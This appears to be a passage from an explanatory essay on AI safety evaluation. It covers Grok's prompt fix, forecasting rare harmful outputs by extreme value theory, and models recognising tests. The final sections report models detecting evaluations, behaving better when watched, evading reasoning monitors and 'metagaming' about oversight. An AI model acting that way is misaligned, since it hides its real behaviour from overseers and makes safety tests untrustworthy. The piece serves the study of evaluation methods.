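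xAI held the prompt responsible and not the underlying model. Removing the instructions was certainly the quickest remedy, but the explanation is incomplete. The line about political correctness asked for well-substantiated claims, and Grok's posts plainly weren't. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which is at least partly a matter of training. To separate the two causes, xAI would have to give the same instructions to other models, or run Grok on the same posts without them.

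At all three companies, problems that the developers' checks had missed or failed to stop became obvious in public use. xAI could correct its fault within a day by deleting a line of text, and OpenAI could return to an earlier set of weights in about the same time once it had decided to. Anthropic needed weeks to correct its faults, mainly because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

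### Forecasting rare outputs

Some failures are so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per reply has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but it would occur about 1,000 times in a billion replies. Even if all 10,000 tests find no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 300,000 failures in a billion replies.

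Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a given query leads to a harmful reply, which they call its elicitation probability. This gives more information per test than recording whether one reply was harmful. For one particular harmful sentence, they can calculate the probability from the model's token probabilities in a single forward pass. For a broader kind of behaviour, they have to generate many replies to the same query and count how many show it.

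Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to include worse ones. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to estimate how quickly the highest probability rises. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Their method assumes that, for large n,

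−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q falls from 4 to 3, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by 0.75. The last two rows of the table are forecasts.

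| One query in | −log₁₀ Q | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

A developer who had tested 1,000 queries would then expect the worst of 100,000 to produce the behaviour about once in 50 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance. For each forecast, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to try to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they predicted the risk for 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings.

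A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts were off by much more. The average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

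In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any reply containing a key part of the instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under many different system prompts. Where no prompt in the test set made the model choose the bad option, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18.

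A service can produce a harmful reply even if it never receives an especially bad query. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, at least one harmful reply is almost certain. A developer who blocked only the worst queries would leave this risk in place.

Jones and colleagues' longest forecasts covered sets of queries about a thousand times larger than the test set. A service may handle a billion queries, a million times more than a test with 1,000, and they expect the method to extend that far. But in an experiment on choosing between two models to write attacks, their forecasts were slightly too high, and the bias grew as they forecast further beyond the test size. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, but real attackers change their approach when one fails.

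*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds on the same idea with a new way to estimate the risk of each query. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 99.99% of queries are below the threshold, 10,000 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. The paper tested its forecasts on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of them to predict the rest. This is a much shorter extrapolation than those of Jones and colleagues, so the test can't show whether the forecasts hold at the scale of a real service.

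### When a model recognises a test

These forecasts also assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognised none of 10,000 tests, a developer would see about ten failures. If it recognised 99% of them, the developer would expect 0.1 failures and have a 90% chance of seeing none. A billion ordinary replies would still contain about a million failures. Extrapolation can't correct this error, because the tests measure the wrong elicitation probabilities.

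Models have recognised tests for some time. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested and told researchers it would "prefer if we were just honest about what's happening". The news site Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being tested much more often in its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did.

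OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In the summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that future Astra models will probably always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach.

That prediction goes beyond the evidence, but the finding makes good test results harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment scores are mostly similar to its predecessor's. This could mean that it behaves about as well in ordinary use, or that it behaves worse but recognises more of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

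A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect measure of whether it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without writing this down, just as it can use a hint without mentioning it. If written signs of recognition increase, the model may be recognising more tests or mentioning them more often. OpenAI studies a broader habit that it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the task. OpenAI considers the habit harmless in itself but necessary for getting round monitoring, and warns that it may not remain visible in the reasoning.

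Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the security exercises described in the previous section, Claude models excused harmful actions by treating real systems as simulated, so tests of that kind may overstate how often the models cause harm in ordinary use. To correct a forecast, a developer would need to know how often a model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

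One way to avoid the problem is to build tests from real use. The blog post *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation* describes a method, published by OpenAI in June 2026, that replays 1.3 million anonymised conversations with a new model before its release. According to the post, the models could barely distinguish the test from real use. OpenAI also simulated deployment using its own staff's use of Codex to forecast GPT-6 Astra's misbehaviour.

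Replayed conversations resemble ordinary use more closely than invented tests do, but each one took place with an earlier model. The new model may reply differently, and the record doesn't contain what the user would have written next. It also can't include requests that people will make only once they learn what the new model can do.
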